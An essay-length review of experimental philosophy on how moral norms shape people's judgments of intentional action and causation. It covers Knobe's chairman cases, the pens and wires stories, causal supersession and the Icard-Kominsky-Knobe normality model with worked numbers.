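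In another pair of Knobe's stories, Jake desperately wants either to win a rifle contest or to inherit money by killing his aunt. If he is an expert marksman, 79% of readers say that he hit the bull's-eye intentionally and 95% that he killed his aunt intentionally. If he is a poor shot whose hand slips, but the bullet still lands in the right place, the figures are 28% and 76%. Jake wants both outcomes, so a difference in desire cannot easily explain why lack of skill matters so much less when he kills someone. Part of the reason may be that hitting a bull's-eye takes more precision, whereas many badly aimed shots would kill a person. The result is also hard to explain with Pettit and Knobe's model, which concerns Jake's attitude to the outcome and not his control over it.

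The philosopher Chandra Sripada looked beyond the chairman's immediate desires to his deeper values. Readers may conclude that a man who dismisses environmental harm so easily has values opposed to protecting the environment. The harm then expresses his values, while the help conflicts with them. Sripada and Konrath argued in 2011 that readers' moral judgments made no further difference once the analysis accounted for these deeper attitudes. Cova disputes this, saying that evaluations still made a difference in his own data.

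Two other proposals rely on what counts against an action. In one, Edouard Machery suggested that people see the harm as a cost the chairman accepts in return for profit, and that they regard accepted costs as intentional. The benefit to the environment is not a cost, so they do not call it intentional. The proposal leaves open who has to see the harm as a cost. If it is the reader, the proposal fails to explain the Nazi law case, because readers presumably don't regard violating that law as a cost. If it is the agent, the proposal has trouble with another of Knobe's stories, in which a terrorist learns that there is a bomb in a nightclub full of Americans he would like to see dead. His son is also inside, so he reluctantly defuses the bomb. Saving the Americans is a cost to him, but only 23% of readers in one study said that he saved them intentionally.

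Hindriks (2014), in *Normativity in Action*, explained the effect by normative reasons, which are considerations that really count for or against an act. On his account, the chairman harms the environment intentionally because he believes that the harm counts against the program and doesn't care. The terrorist also sees a reason against what he does, but he takes it seriously and acts with regret, so his rescue of the Americans is not intentional. This account is attractive because whether an act counts as intentional would depend only on the agent's mind, including his moral beliefs, and not on the morals of whoever is judging him.

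Cova tested Hindriks's account by giving the agent and the reader opposite values. Joe, who grew up in a racist family, believes that black people ought to die but feels no hatred towards them. He diverts a runaway trolley to save five white workers. In one version this kills a black worker, and in the other it also saves one. Joe says in both cases that he doesn't care about the black worker. By his own standards he has a reason against saving the black worker and none against killing him, so the account predicts that readers will not call the death intentional. But they rated the killing 4.30 out of 7 for intentionality, compared with 3.07 for saving the black worker. These figures come from the 83 of 100 readers who regarded the black worker's fate as a side effect.

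Joe's readers therefore seem to have answered according to their own values, though 4.30 is only just above the midpoint. They also thought Joe wanted the death slightly more than the rescue. Across both versions, readers' ratings of intention correlated more strongly with his attitude (.43) than with the attitude they expected him to have (−.25). Non-moral factors probably still had some influence.

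In a second study, Cova asked readers whether the chairman thought the effect on the environment was a reason not to start the program. Readers rejected this almost equally in both versions, at 1.65 for harm and 1.88 for help. If they do not think the chairman recognised a reason against the program, Hindriks's explanation of the original effect fails. Hindriks might answer that the question was ambiguous. A reader could think the chairman knew the harm was a good reason not to start, but deny that it "counted" as a reason for him because he gave it no weight.

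### What remains after desires and beliefs

Stories that match one factor at a time leave open whether several non-moral factors together could explain the effect. To test this, the last two studies by Cova and colleagues compared good and bad side effects, measured readers' moral evaluations and a range of non-moral factors, and included them all in the same statistical analysis. Moral evaluations still mediated the effect of the story's version (good or bad) on judgments of intention. In a later summary, Cova specifies that these evaluations concerned the attitude readers morally expected of the agent, as in Pettit and Knobe's model.

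A mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. It first estimates how much that variable differs between versions of the story. It then estimates how much the final answer changes with the variable among people who read the same version and gave the same ratings on the other factors. Multiplying the two estimates gives the mediated part of the effect. In Cova's own chairman study, the attitude that readers expected differed by about 3.3 points between the versions, and their ratings of intention differed by 3.7. Suppose that, among otherwise similar readers, each additional point of expected attitude went with an additional half point of intention. The expected attitude would then account for about 1.7 of the 3.7 points.

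The result counts against the claim that the non-moral factors, as the researchers measured them, explain the whole asymmetry. It does not show that moral evaluation causes the rest, because the researchers did not randomly assign readers' moral evaluations. Readers' judgments about intention could instead affect their moral evaluations, or another characteristic, such as a strong attachment to nature, could affect both.

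The analysis also measures desire imperfectly, since a single rating captures only part of what a reader has inferred about the chairman's motives. If the moral rating is related to the part that the desire rating misses, moral evaluation will appear to have its own effect even if only inferred desire affects people's answers. Cova and colleagues' conclusion that moral evaluations play an "irreducible" role is therefore too strong, unless they mean only that the factors they measured did not account for that role. The analysis also cannot distinguish between the competence and bias accounts, since people's evaluations affect their answers under both.

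### A moral concept or a word with a moving standard

Even if moral expectations affect how people use "intentionally", their understanding of other minds need not be deeply moral. Egré and Cova told people about a fire in a school with ten children, in which five died and five survived. Most people agreed that many children had died but denied that many had survived, although they knew the numbers were equal. Cova argues that it would be absurd to conclude that our ability to count depends on morality. The standard for "many" depends on what we hope and expect, and the standard for "intentionally" may too, while the word still describes the agent's mind.

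Another possibility is that "intentionally" has several ordinary meanings and the story determines which one comes to mind. Nichols and Ulatowski asked people to explain their answers about the chairman. Those who said he did not act intentionally tended to mention his motives, and those who said he did tended to mention his knowledge. Cova, Dupoux and Jacob distinguish three meanings: acting out of a desire for the outcome, acting without being forced, and acting with control instead of by luck. Readers expect people to favour helping the environment, so they ask whether the chairman wanted to help it. He did not, so they say he did not help intentionally. They expect people to be against harming it, so they ask whether he harmed it unwillingly. He did not, so they call the harm intentional. The rifle contest would bring the third meaning to mind because it draws attention to skill, which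 the aunt's murder does not. This explanation could also account for why some people agreed with both of Sytsma and colleagues' apparently contradictory statements.

McGuire (2014) argues that recent experiments favour the view that the effect is an artifact of hypothetical stories and does not reflect how people ordinarily use words like "intentionally". If he is right, the competence account would explain little beyond answers to questionnaires. Almost all the evidence in this debate comes from short fictional cases, so studies of how people describe real decisions would be valuable.

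The pragmatic account has lost the most support, because people still call the harm intentional when they can condemn it in other ways. For the bias accounts, the evidence suggests that emotion does not cause the effect and that blame is not its only cause, though blame may still enlarge it. No single non-moral factor explains the results for all the stories, although inferred desire probably explains a substantial part of the gap. The evidence best fits some version of the idea that people compare the agent's attitude with the one they expect, perhaps combined with the idea that "intentional" has several meanings.

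This idea is usually part of a competence account, which holds that the majority is right about both chairmen. A defender of the bias account could accept the same mechanism but insist that "intentionally" should have a fixed standard, and the experiments do not settle that disagreement. However, other words also have standards that vary with expectations, and nobody says people are mistaken when they call room-temperature coffee cold. This makes it more plausible that most people answer both chairman questions correctly, as they understand the word.

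## The professor, the assistant and the missing pens

"Intentionally" describes a state of mind, and people may reasonably differ about how favourable an attitude has to be before the word applies. "Caused" seems to leave less room for disagreement, because it describes how one event depended on another, and that should not change with who was in the right. Knobe and Fraser (2008), in *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, used a story about an office to test whether moral judgments affect people's answers about cause.

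The receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but faculty members are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take them, and the receptionist has sent the faculty repeated e-mails about the rule. One Monday morning Professor Smith and an assistant walk past the desk, and each takes a pen. Later that day the receptionist needs to write down an important message and finds no pens left.

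According to Hitchcock and Knobe, each reader rated only one of two statements, "Professor Smith caused the problem" or "The administrative assistant caused the problem", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The averages were 5.2 for Smith and 2.8 for the assistant, so readers tended to agree that Smith caused the problem and disagree that the assistant did. Rarity cannot explain the difference because, as *The good, the bad, and the timely* points out, both acts were equally typical and made the shortage equally likely.

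This comparison is less well controlled than the one between the two chairmen, because it is between two characters in a single story. Smith has a name and a title while the assistant has neither, and readers may expect a professor to have more influence over what happens in his department. In *Cause, ‘Cause’, and Norm*, Schwenkler and Sievers avoided this problem by rewriting the story in two versions, changing who was allowed to use the pens, and asking about Smith in both. Readers rated the statement that he caused the problem at 5.32 when the rule excluded faculty members and 3.70 when it excluded assistants. The rule therefore affects people's answers in itself, though these figures come from only about 70 people, not counting another 55 who failed a comprehension check.

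### Being a cause and being the cause

The phrase "caused the problem" is vague. At a minimum, it could mean that the problem would not have occurred without the person's action, which philosophers call counterfactual dependence. Both Smith and the assistant meet this test, because the receptionist would have had a pen if either of them had left theirs on the desk.

But people usually mean something else when they say that one thing caused another. Hitchcock and Knobe imagine a student who fails a test. She would not have failed if a lion had eaten her teacher, but nobody would say that the lion's absence caused her to fail. An outcome can also have a cause it doesn't depend on. In another of their examples, an assassin poisons a man's drink while a backup is ready to do it if the assassin doesn't. The man would have died either way, but it was the assassin who caused his death.

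Many philosophers think that everything that contributed to an outcome in the right way is equally a cause of it. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and that we have no right to call just one of them the cause. David Lewis said he had nothing to say about how people single out "the" cause. By this standard Smith and the assistant are both causes, and a reader who denies that the assistant was a cause is mistaken.

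In ordinary conversation, though, people often single out causes. For example, they say that a spark caused the fire without mentioning the oxygen. *Plural Causes* calls this causal selection and notes that people will select more than one cause if the case allows it. A reader who gives the assistant a 2 may be doing this. She may know that the pens would have lasted without the assistant, and mean only that the assistant is not the person to name when someone asks what went wrong.

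Schwenkler and Sievers found some evidence that readers do not misjudge the underlying events. Their version of the story says only that Smith and the assistant each went to look for a pen, so readers had to infer who took one. Readers agreed about equally that Smith "took a pen from the receptionist's desk" whether the rule excluded him (5.82) or not (5.97). In further experiments, norms also had no effect on judgments using many other specific causal verbs, except for some verbs that are negative in themselves. Schwenkler and Sievers conclude that norms affect statements that assign responsibility, not causal judgment in general. They concede that the result for "took" supports this only weakly. Smith's taking a pen did not depend on what the assistant did, so theories that explain the effect by counterfactual thinking might not predict it there either.

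Selection is hardest to avoid when the cause is something a person failed to do. In an earlier story of Knobe's, Lauren's job in a factory includes oiling the machines and Jane's does not. Neither oils a machine, and it breaks down. On a scale from 0 to 6, readers rated the claim that Lauren caused the breakdown at 3.34 and the claim that Jane did at 0.37. Yet the breakdown depended as much on Jane's inaction as on Lauren's, and on that of anyone else who could have oiled the machine. A concept of cause that ignored whose job it was would have to count all of these failures as causes. *Following the FAD* compares three theories of causation with people's answers to the same story and argues that the theories don't match the answers because they still give too little weight to rules about what people should do.

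### Inflation and supersession

In the original pens story, Professor Smith breaks the rule and the assistant keeps it. People could rate Smith as more of a cause than the assistant because breaking the rule makes Smith seem more of a cause, or because it makes the assistant seem less of one. The first effect is called abnormal inflation, in which people judge a factor to be more of a cause when it violates a norm and the outcome needed both it and another factor. The second is called causal supersession, in which people judge a factor to be less of a cause when another factor violates a norm.

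Courts reasoned in the second way long before psychologists studied it. In *Carter v. Towne* (1870), the defendant had sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid the gunpowder where they knew the child could find it, and the child found it and was injured. The court held that the defendant had not caused the injury, because the mother and aunt had been negligent. In *Causal superseding*, Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015) investigated whether ordinary people also reason this way.

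They separated the two effects by keeping one person's conduct the same and varying the other's. In their first story, Sue buys the left half of a pair of bookends from an antique shop. Bill either buys the right half from a friend or steals it from him. When Bill stole it, readers rated him as more of a cause of their having the pair (5.97, compared with 4.80 when he bought it). They rated Sue as less of a cause (3.37, compared with 4.40), although her actions were the same in both versions.

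Kominsky and colleagues meant the outcome to be neutral, but readers thought owning the pair was much worse if Bill had stolen his half, so they might have wanted to blame Bill and excuse Sue. In a second experiment, with 120 people, Billy and Suzy both log in to a central computer at 9 am. Billy either has permission to do this or doesn't. Together they accidentally delete some e-mails containing either dangerous viruses or important customer information. Across both outcomes, breaking the rule raised Billy's average causal rating from 3.97 to 5.98 and lowered Suzy's from 4.12 to 2.13, so inflation and supersession contributed about equally to the gap.

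Suzy's rating fell even when the e-mails contained viruses and readers thought it very good that they were gone, so readers had nothing to excuse her for. The published averages imply that her rating fell by about 2.6 points when the outcome was bad and 1.4 when it was good. This difference was not statistically significant, but an experiment of this size could easily miss a real one. It is also in the direction we would expect if a wish to excuse her added to the effect.

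Kominsky and colleagues tested whether people treat causation as a fixed amount, so that Suzy must seem less of a cause if Billy seems more of one. Billy and Suzy both enter an office at 9 am, and a motion detector goes off. In one version the detector goes off only if two people enter, and in the other one person is enough. A final experiment replaced the people with a coin and two dice. In one version Alex wins only if he gets heads and rolls high enough, and in the other either is enough. The dice must total more than 2 (a 35 in 36 chance) or more than 11 (a 1 in 36 chance). The table shows how strongly readers thought that the unchanged factor, either Suzy or the coin, was responsible for the outcome.

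| Story | What the outcome needed | Other factor normal | Other factor abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion detector | Both people | 4.11 | 2.46 |
| Motion detector | Either person | 4.62 | 4.53 |
| Coin and dice | Both results | 5.19 | 2.88 |
| Coin and dice | Either result | 4.27 | 4.46 |

Supersession occurred only when the outcome needed both factors. If people divided a fixed amount of causation between Billy and Suzy, Suzy's rating should also have fallen when her arrival alone was enough. The pattern is also hard to explain as an attempt to excuse her, since Billy broke the same rule in both versions.

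Hitchcock and Knobe's idea that norms affect which alternatives people consider does explain it. When Billy breaks a rule, readers think about what would have happened if he had kept it. If the detector needs two people, it would have stayed silent, so Suzy's arrival was enough only because Billy misbehaved. If the detector needs one, her arrival would have set it off anyway. Later researchers turned this reasoning into a formal model. The same idea explains inflation, because when people imagine the rule-breaker doing the right thing, they notice that the outcome would not have occurred.

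Older experiments support the claim that people imagine more normal alternatives to what happened. Kahneman and Tversky told people about a Mr Jones, who died when a lorry hit his car on the way home. Readers who learned that he had left work early tended to complete a sentence beginning "if only" by wishing he had left at his regular time. Those who learned that he had taken an unusual route tended to wish he had taken his regular one.

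The dice experiment shows that supersession does not require wrongdoing, but it does not settle whether moral and statistical norms work in the same way. Readers rated the statement that Alex won "because of the coin flip", which does not use the word "caused". And when the dice succeed 35 times in 36, the coin practically decides the game, so probability alone is a sensible reason to give it most of the credit. That reasoning does not apply to Suzy, so the two effects could have the same pattern for partly different reasons.

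### Wires and levers

Hitchcock and Knobe looked for stories in which a norm is broken but nobody is to blame for the outcome. In one, an intern wants to give a new drug to a patient with kidney problems and needs two signatures. The pharmacist checks that the drug is in stock and signs. The doctor knows that the drug can have dangerous side effects and that hospital policy forbids this use of it, but she signs too. The patient recovers unharmed. Readers rated the doctor's decision as more of a cause of the recovery than the pharmacist's (3.9 versus 2.5).

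People don't blame anyone for a recovery, so this case counts against blame as the explanation. But the doctor had to decide whether the treatment was suitable, while the pharmacist only had to look in a cupboard. Readers may therefore have thought that the doctor's decision had more to do with the recovery, regardless of the policy.

The other story has no people in it. A machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire both touch the battery, but not if only one does. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery, and the red wire is supposed to stay in another part of the machine. One day both wires touch the battery, and the machine short-circuits. Readers gave an average rating of 4.9 to the statement that the red wire's contact caused the short circuit and 2.7 to the same statement about the black wire. The study had 3,422 participants, including 327 who said they were philosophy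 professors or had doctorates in philosophy. The philosophers gave both statements higher ratings, 5.3 and 3.5, but the gap was similar. The article prints the same two averages for the philosophers' answers to the drug story, with a different test statistic, so one pair may be a copying error. In *Causal Stories*, a benchmark for language models, nine of 25 people disagreed with the majority and said that the black wire did cause the short circuit.

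The norm here is functional, but a red wire that belongs elsewhere presumably doesn't touch the battery very often, so readers could be responding to how rare the contact is. Phillips and Kominsky removed this ambiguity in *Causation and norms of proper functioning* with a vending machine that malfunctions all the time. Professor Smith always pulls its red lever and an administrative assistant always pulls the black one. Later, a student who needs a pencil for a test can't get one. In one version, both levers work properly, but faculty members are not allowed to take pencils and Smith knows it. In another, Smith has done nothing wrong, because he wants an eraser and doesn't know that the eraser lever often delivers a broken pencil as well.

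When Smith broke the rule, people tended to name him rather than the assistant as the cause of the problem, but they showed no similar preference for the red lever over the black one. When the red lever malfunctioned, they tended to name it over the black one, but did not similarly favour Smith over the assistant. In each case, the norm affected judgments of the person or lever it applied to. In separate ratings, participants indicated that they expected the malfunction and didn't think Smith was wrong to pull the lever. The main analysis left out 145 of the 403 participants for failing comprehension questions, but the key results held when Phillips and Kominsky relaxed this requirement.

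All this would rule out blame only if people don't blame wires and levers, and some evidence suggests they do. Sytsma's *Crossed Wires* (2021) repeated the wire story in six studies with a total of 1,492 people, and also asked about responsibility and blame. Participants tended to assign both to the red wire. Sytsma thinks they used the words in a normative but not distinctively moral way.

His finding undermines the simple argument that nobody could be blaming a wire, but it does not show that blame produces the causal judgment. When people say a storm was responsible for damage to a roof, they mean little more than that the storm caused it. If his participants used "responsible" this way, their ratings of responsibility would match their ratings of causation whichever judgment came first.

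### Blame, accountability and responsibility

Three rival accounts connect the causal answer to a judgment about the person. Mark Alicke's blame account is a bias account, like his view of the chairman. Alicke argues that people exaggerate a wrongdoer's part in the outcome to justify blaming him. In a 1992 study, he told people about a driver who collided with another car while speeding home. They rated the driver as more of a cause if he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine from his parents than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for them.

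When Sytsma repeated the study, people also thought the man with the cocaine was a worse driver. They may have inferred a fact about his driving that was relevant to what caused the collision, as the non-moral account would predict. Otherwise the result looks like a clear case of bias, because a driver's reason for speeding should make no difference to what caused a collision.

Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann argue instead that "cause" is ambiguous. People often take the question of whether a person caused some harm to be about who is accountable for it, but when the question is about an object, they take it to be about how the harm came about.

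They tested this with a story about two gardeners, Alex and Benni. The owner, Tom, has read that using more than one kind of fertilizer could damage his plants and decides that both men should use only fertilizer A. Alex does, Benni uses fertilizer B, and the plants they tend together dry up. Some readers were asked whether each gardener was a cause, others whether each gardener's application of fertilizer was, and others whether the application of each chemical was. Benni's violation affected answers about the gardeners but not about the chemicals, even though he did the damage with the chemical. Other versions varied what Benni knew and why he used the wrong fertilizer. He picks it up by accident, Tom forgets to tell him about the decision, or Alex lies to him to get him into trouble. People's answers changed with how much Benni was at fault.

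Phillips and Kominsky replicated these results after first asking readers whether it was relevant to consider what each gardener could have done differently. The answers to that question followed much the same pattern as the causal ones. They think people imagine Benni obeying Tom but don't imagine a different chemical, so the counterfactual account can also explain why the chemicals' ratings did not change. The argument isn't very strong, because we also ask "what could he have done differently?" about a person who is at fault, so an accountability judgment could produce both sets of answers.

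The vending machine case distinguishes the two accounts better. Nobody holds a lever morally accountable, so on Samland and Waldmann's account the malfunction should not have affected causal judgments. Phillips and Kominsky also ran an experiment in which Smith broke no rule and the levers that he and the assistant used worked properly. They asked participants to think of alternatives to what one of the agents or objects did, and this affected causal judgments in the same way as breaking a norm. This is the most direct evidence that thinking about alternatives can produce the effect by itself. Participants might still interpret "cause" as a question about accountability in some of the stories about people, and the two processes could easily occur together.

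Sytsma, Livengood and Rose proposed the responsibility account in *Two types of typicality*. They argue that the ordinary concept of causing, at least when we apply it to people, is close to the concept of being responsible for something. On this competence account, someone who says that only Smith caused the problem has made no mistake. Schwenkler and Sievers cite a study of written and spoken English that fits this account. In that study, the most common use of "cause" was to hold a person responsible for something bad, which was not the case for similar verbs such as "generate" or "produce".

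The responsibility account also predicts that what the agent knew and wanted matters a great deal. Sytsma found that norm-breaking had only a marginal effect of its own once he controlled for foreknowledge and desire. Kirfel and Phillips's results for agents who break a norm unknowingly fit both this account and the blame account.

### Causes of things that have not happened yet

People usually assign blame for an outcome after it happens, so in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, Paul Henne and colleagues asked about future outcomes. In the first of their four experiments, 275 people watched short videos in which two balls collide and one of them rolls towards a goal through a forked tube that a paddle can block. Before each video, they learned either that the balls were not supposed to collide or that the paddle was not supposed to behave as it did. The video stopped before the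 ball reached the goal. People then chose what "will cause the ball to reach the goal" from a menu of the collision, the paddle, the tube and some other event.

They chose the collision or the paddle more often when it was the one that broke the rule. The effect appeared in all three videos, though it was much weaker in one. In the fourth experiment, Henne and colleagues varied how much the moving objects seemed like agents, and this made no difference to the effect.

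A ball reaching a goal is not a bad outcome, so it is hard to see whom these people could have wanted to blame, or for what. Henne and colleagues allow that a blame account could be extended to cover blame that people expect to feel later. Another worry is that the procedure made the rule very prominent. Participants read it, answered a question about it and then read it again just before the video. They also saw every video under both rules, so they could notice that the rule had changed and may have concluded that the researchers wanted them to use it. The menu let them choose only one cause, which encouraged them to favor one over the others. The finding is good evidence that people can select causes by norms without blaming anyone, but weaker evidence that they do so when nobody has drawn their attention to a rule.

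### Rules with no point

Hitchcock and Knobe think there is a good reason to judge causes this way. We want to know what caused a problem largely because we want to prevent the next one, and it usually makes sense to change whatever was abnormal. The department could keep pens on the desk by making the professor obey the rule, or by letting him keep taking them and stopping the assistant instead. Both would work, but the second would inconvenience someone who had done nothing wrong. In the machine example, an electrician can restore the original design by moving the red wire, whereas moving the black one might cause a new fault. The argument also applies to good outcomes. A hospital that wanted more patients to receive the new drug would have to persuade its doctors, since the pharmacists already sign.

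This defence works only if following the norm would have helped. Güver and Kneer (2025), in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, describe a man called Mark who is rollerblading on a footpath behind a pedestrian. A cat jumps out of the bushes, the startled pedestrian steps into Mark's way, and they collide. People overwhelmingly name the cat as the cause, but if a rule forbids rollerblading on the path, they overwhelmingly name Mark. That rule might well exist to prevent such collisions, so a better test of the defence is whether people still name Mark when the rule he breaks has nothing to do with them.

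In five preregistered experiments with 2,688 people, Güver and Kneer studied two kinds of irrelevant rule. Some are sensible but have no bearing on the harm, such as a rule that skaters must wear helmets when a pedestrian is hurt. Others have no justification at all, such as a rule against skating in a grey shirt. People still judged agents who broke such rules to be more of a cause of the harm than agents who broke none. Differences in whether the agent foresaw the harm, wanted it or should have foreseen it did not explain the effect.

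Güver and Kneer see this result as support for a bias account. It is a serious problem for the responsibility account, because Sytsma himself says the norm-breaking act must be connected to the outcome. A supporter could reply that someone who ignores even a silly rule seems careless in general, and that carelessness is relevant to a collision. Güver and Kneer measured the most likely inferences but could not measure all of them. The result is less of a problem for Samland and Waldmann's account, which says only that people sometimes hear "cause" as a question about accountability, not that they will answer it sensibly.

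They also think the result counts against the counterfactual account, since Mark would have hit the pedestrian just as hard in a blue shirt. But Mark could have obeyed the rule against skating in a grey shirt either by changing his shirt or by not skating, and a reader who imagines him not skating will conclude that the collision would not have happened. This defence of the counterfactual account would not work if the rule had no bearing on whether he skated, such as a rule about returning library books.

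Even if readers do reason like that, their answer probably isn't a good one. Enforcing the shirt rule would be a poor way to prevent collisions, so Hitchcock and Knobe's justification doesn't apply, and Güver and Kneer assume that all sides agree that such a rule is irrelevant to causation. Someone who says that Mark caused the accident because of his shirt has probably made a mistake, whereas someone who says that Smith caused the shortage of pens is probably using "cause" as most people do. A single mechanism could produce both answers. Whether a norm-dependent answer is right therefore seems to depend on whether the norm is relevant to the outcome, and we can't tell that from the answer alone.

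The defence also assumes that people agree about the norm. Hitchcock and Knobe cite an experiment in which opponents and supporters of abortion made different causal judgments about acts intended to bring about the death of a fetus. Each group would presumably direct attention to what it thought should change, and we could not tell which group was right from how the events depended on one another.

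## A model of how norms enter causal judgment, with numbers

Hitchcock and Knobe's idea that norms affect which alternatives people consider leaves open how large the effect should be and whether it could ever reverse. In *Normality and actual causal strength*, Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) turned the idea into a formula that gives a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly one event caused another on a particular occasion. They designed it to reproduce inflation and supersession, but they noticed that it also implied an effect nobody had reported, in which a person who breaks a rule should, in some situations, seem less of a cause than one who keeps it.

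### Imagining Billy absent and imagining him present

They tested this with the story in which Billy and Suzy set off a motion detector. The detector needs two people to set it off in one version and only one in the other. Suzy is always supposed to be there, but Billy is supposed to stay away in some versions. Kominsky and colleagues had asked to what extent Suzy was a cause, while Icard and colleagues asked about Billy.

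According to the model, people answer by imagining different ways the morning could have gone. Sometimes they imagine Billy absent and test whether he was necessary, by keeping the rest of the morning as it was, including Suzy's arrival, and checking whether the detector stays silent. Other times they imagine Billy present and test whether he was sufficient, by letting other things vary, so that Suzy may or may not turn up, and checking whether the detector still goes off. Billy's causal strength is the share of imagined mornings in which he passes the test.

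Norms affect how often people imagine each possibility. Let C be the factor they are judging and A the other factor, and let pC and pA be the probabilities that people imagine each of them present. An event that is usual or permitted has a high p, and one that is rare or forbidden has a low p. These are not beliefs about how likely the events are. A reader could know that Billy ignores the rule nine days out of ten and still find it natural to imagine him staying away. The general formula is:

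strength of C = (1 − pC) × necessity of C + pC × sufficiency of C

Suppose that the detector needs two people. Without Billy it would have stayed silent, so his necessity is 1. With Billy it goes off only if Suzy is there too, so his sufficiency is pA. This gives:

strength of C when the outcome needs both = (1 − pC) + pC × pA

The right-hand side equals 1 − pC × (1 − pA), so C loses strength only to the extent that people imagine C happening without A.

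If one person is enough, Suzy would have set off the detector without Billy, and his necessity is 0. His presence guarantees the outcome, so his sufficiency is 1. Only the second half of the general formula remains:

strength of C when either is enough = pC

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.9 for a factor that obeys a norm and 0.2 for one that breaks it. The table shows the strength of C in each case.

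| Who breaks a norm | Outcome needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Only C | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Only A | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.84 | 0.20 |

When the detector needs both people and only Billy breaks the rule, his score rises from 0.91 to 0.98, which is inflation. Suzy's score falls from 0.91 to 0.28, which is supersession. Her score is in the "Only A" row because, from her side, Billy is the other factor. When one person is enough, Billy's breaking the rule doesn't change Suzy's score, as Kominsky and colleagues found. His own score falls from 0.90 to 0.20, because readers now often imagine him absent and see that Suzy would have set off the detector anyway.

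### Breaking a rule and seeming less of a cause

Icard and colleagues called this predicted fall "abnormal deflation". They tested for it with the motion detector story and three new ones, in which a bridge collapses, information disappears from a network, or a car starts. Each of the 426 people in the analysis read one version of one story and rated, from 1 to 7, the statement that Billy caused the outcome. A second experiment, with 370 people, tested rarity instead of wrongdoing. In one story, a professor applies for new computers. Depending on the version, she needs approval from both of two committees or from either one, and the budget committee approves applications almost always or almost never.

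| Type of norm | What the outcome needed | Factor obeys the norm | Factor breaks the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Both | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| Prescriptive | Either | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Statistical | Both | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| Statistical | Either | 4.67 | 3.89 |

Both experiments showed the reversal. A wish to blame Billy can't easily explain it, since people who wanted to blame him would rate him higher whether or not the detector needed two people. This is some of the best evidence against the view that blame explains the whole effect of norms on causal judgment, though blame may still play a smaller role. When the outcome needed both people, breaking the rule raised Billy's rating least in the story about the car, the only one with a good outcome. Icard and colleagues suggest that people may also be reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with something good.

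The reversal is weaker evidence about the mental process behind these judgments. Icard and colleagues did not test whether people run through imagined mornings, and they say the formula could be right even if people don't. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) derives the same reversal by asking which cause a speaker should mention to help a listener who wants to control similar outcomes. If the outcome needs both factors, the speaker should mention the rare one, since the common one will usually be there already. If either is enough, she should mention the common one, because the rare one is usually missing and the outcome then depends on the common one. This account is compatible with mental simulation, but it shows that the reversal could come from how people choose what is helpful to say, rather than from how they think about causes.

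### When both people break the rule

The model also predicts that when the outcome needs both factors, C's violation raises C's score more if A breaks its norm too. In the table of invented scores, C's violation adds only 0.07 (from 0.91 to 0.98) when A obeys its norm, but 0.56 (from 0.28 to 0.84) when A breaks it. C's violation makes people test C's necessity more often and its sufficiency less often. C always passes the necessity test, so this shift raises its score only slightly if it would usually pass the sufficiency test anyway. The shift raises the score much more when A breaks its norm, because people then seldom imagine A present, and C usually fails the sufficiency test.

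In general, C's violation adds the drop in pC multiplied by (1 − pA). The difference between the two increases, which statisticians call an interaction, is therefore the drop in pC multiplied by the drop in pA, here 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Under the formula, the interaction must be positive whenever breaking a norm lowers both probabilities, but it can be very small if either drop is small.

*Inflated inflation and superseded supersession* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2019) reported the predicted interaction in a study of 1,008 people. A fuller article, *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022), describes an experiment with 1,000 people and five stories about Sam and Brook. In one, Sam and Brook take a library's only two copies of a new book. Each either borrows his copy properly or, because he owes late fees, slips it into his bag when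 nobody is looking. Breaking the rule raised Sam's causal rating by 2.30 points on a seven-point scale when Brook had behaved properly and by 2.75 when Brook had broken the rule too. The 2019 and 2022 moral studies are so similar that they may share data, so it is safer not to count them as independent confirmations.

The article's second experiment tested norms of proper functioning with 3,000 people. One story was about two wires that make a machine buzz if both touch its battery, and the other about an alien's organs. Here the increase was 0.98 points when the other part was working as it should and 1.55 when it wasn't. Gill and colleagues had preregistered both predictions, and only the model gave them reason to expect the interaction.

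The result for morality is less certain than one might expect from the sample size. The interaction was only 0.45 points, with a p-value of about .02, and it could partly come from the response scale. Sam's average rating was about 5.5 when he broke the rule, so many readers must have chosen 6 or 7. This left little room for Brook's good behaviour to raise his rating. That limit would create an interaction in the predicted direction even if the two violations had separate effects on what readers thought. The machine-parts experiment had a larger interaction and more participants, but the same concern applies.

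### Where the formula fits badly

If the formula's scores correspond directly to positions on the scale, the ratings it predicts are much too high. When both people obey the norm and p is the same for each, the formula becomes 1 − p + p², which is never below 0.75, or 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. The actual average rating for Billy in such cases was 3.37. A defender of the formula can reply that it is meant to predict only which ratings are higher than others, because people may use the scale differently.

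This reply does not explain the relative sizes of the two effects. Starting from a case in which both people obey, C's violation raises C's score by (1 − p) times the drop in p, and A's violation lowers C's score by p times the same drop. Inflation can therefore exceed supersession only if p is less than a half, which means people imagine a permitted act happening less than half the time. In the stories about Sam and Brook, inflation was 2.30 points and supersession was 0.88, which would require a p of about 0.28, a strangely low value for a normal act such as borrowing a library book.

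With the wires and organs, supersession was the larger effect (1.49 points, compared with 0.98), and the implied p is about 0.6. The contrast suggests that something besides the imagined alternatives raises the ratings of people who misbehave, and blame is an obvious candidate. But readers also answered different questions in the two experiments, rating whether Sam "caused" the shortage in one and whether the machine buzzed "because" the red wire touched the battery in the other.

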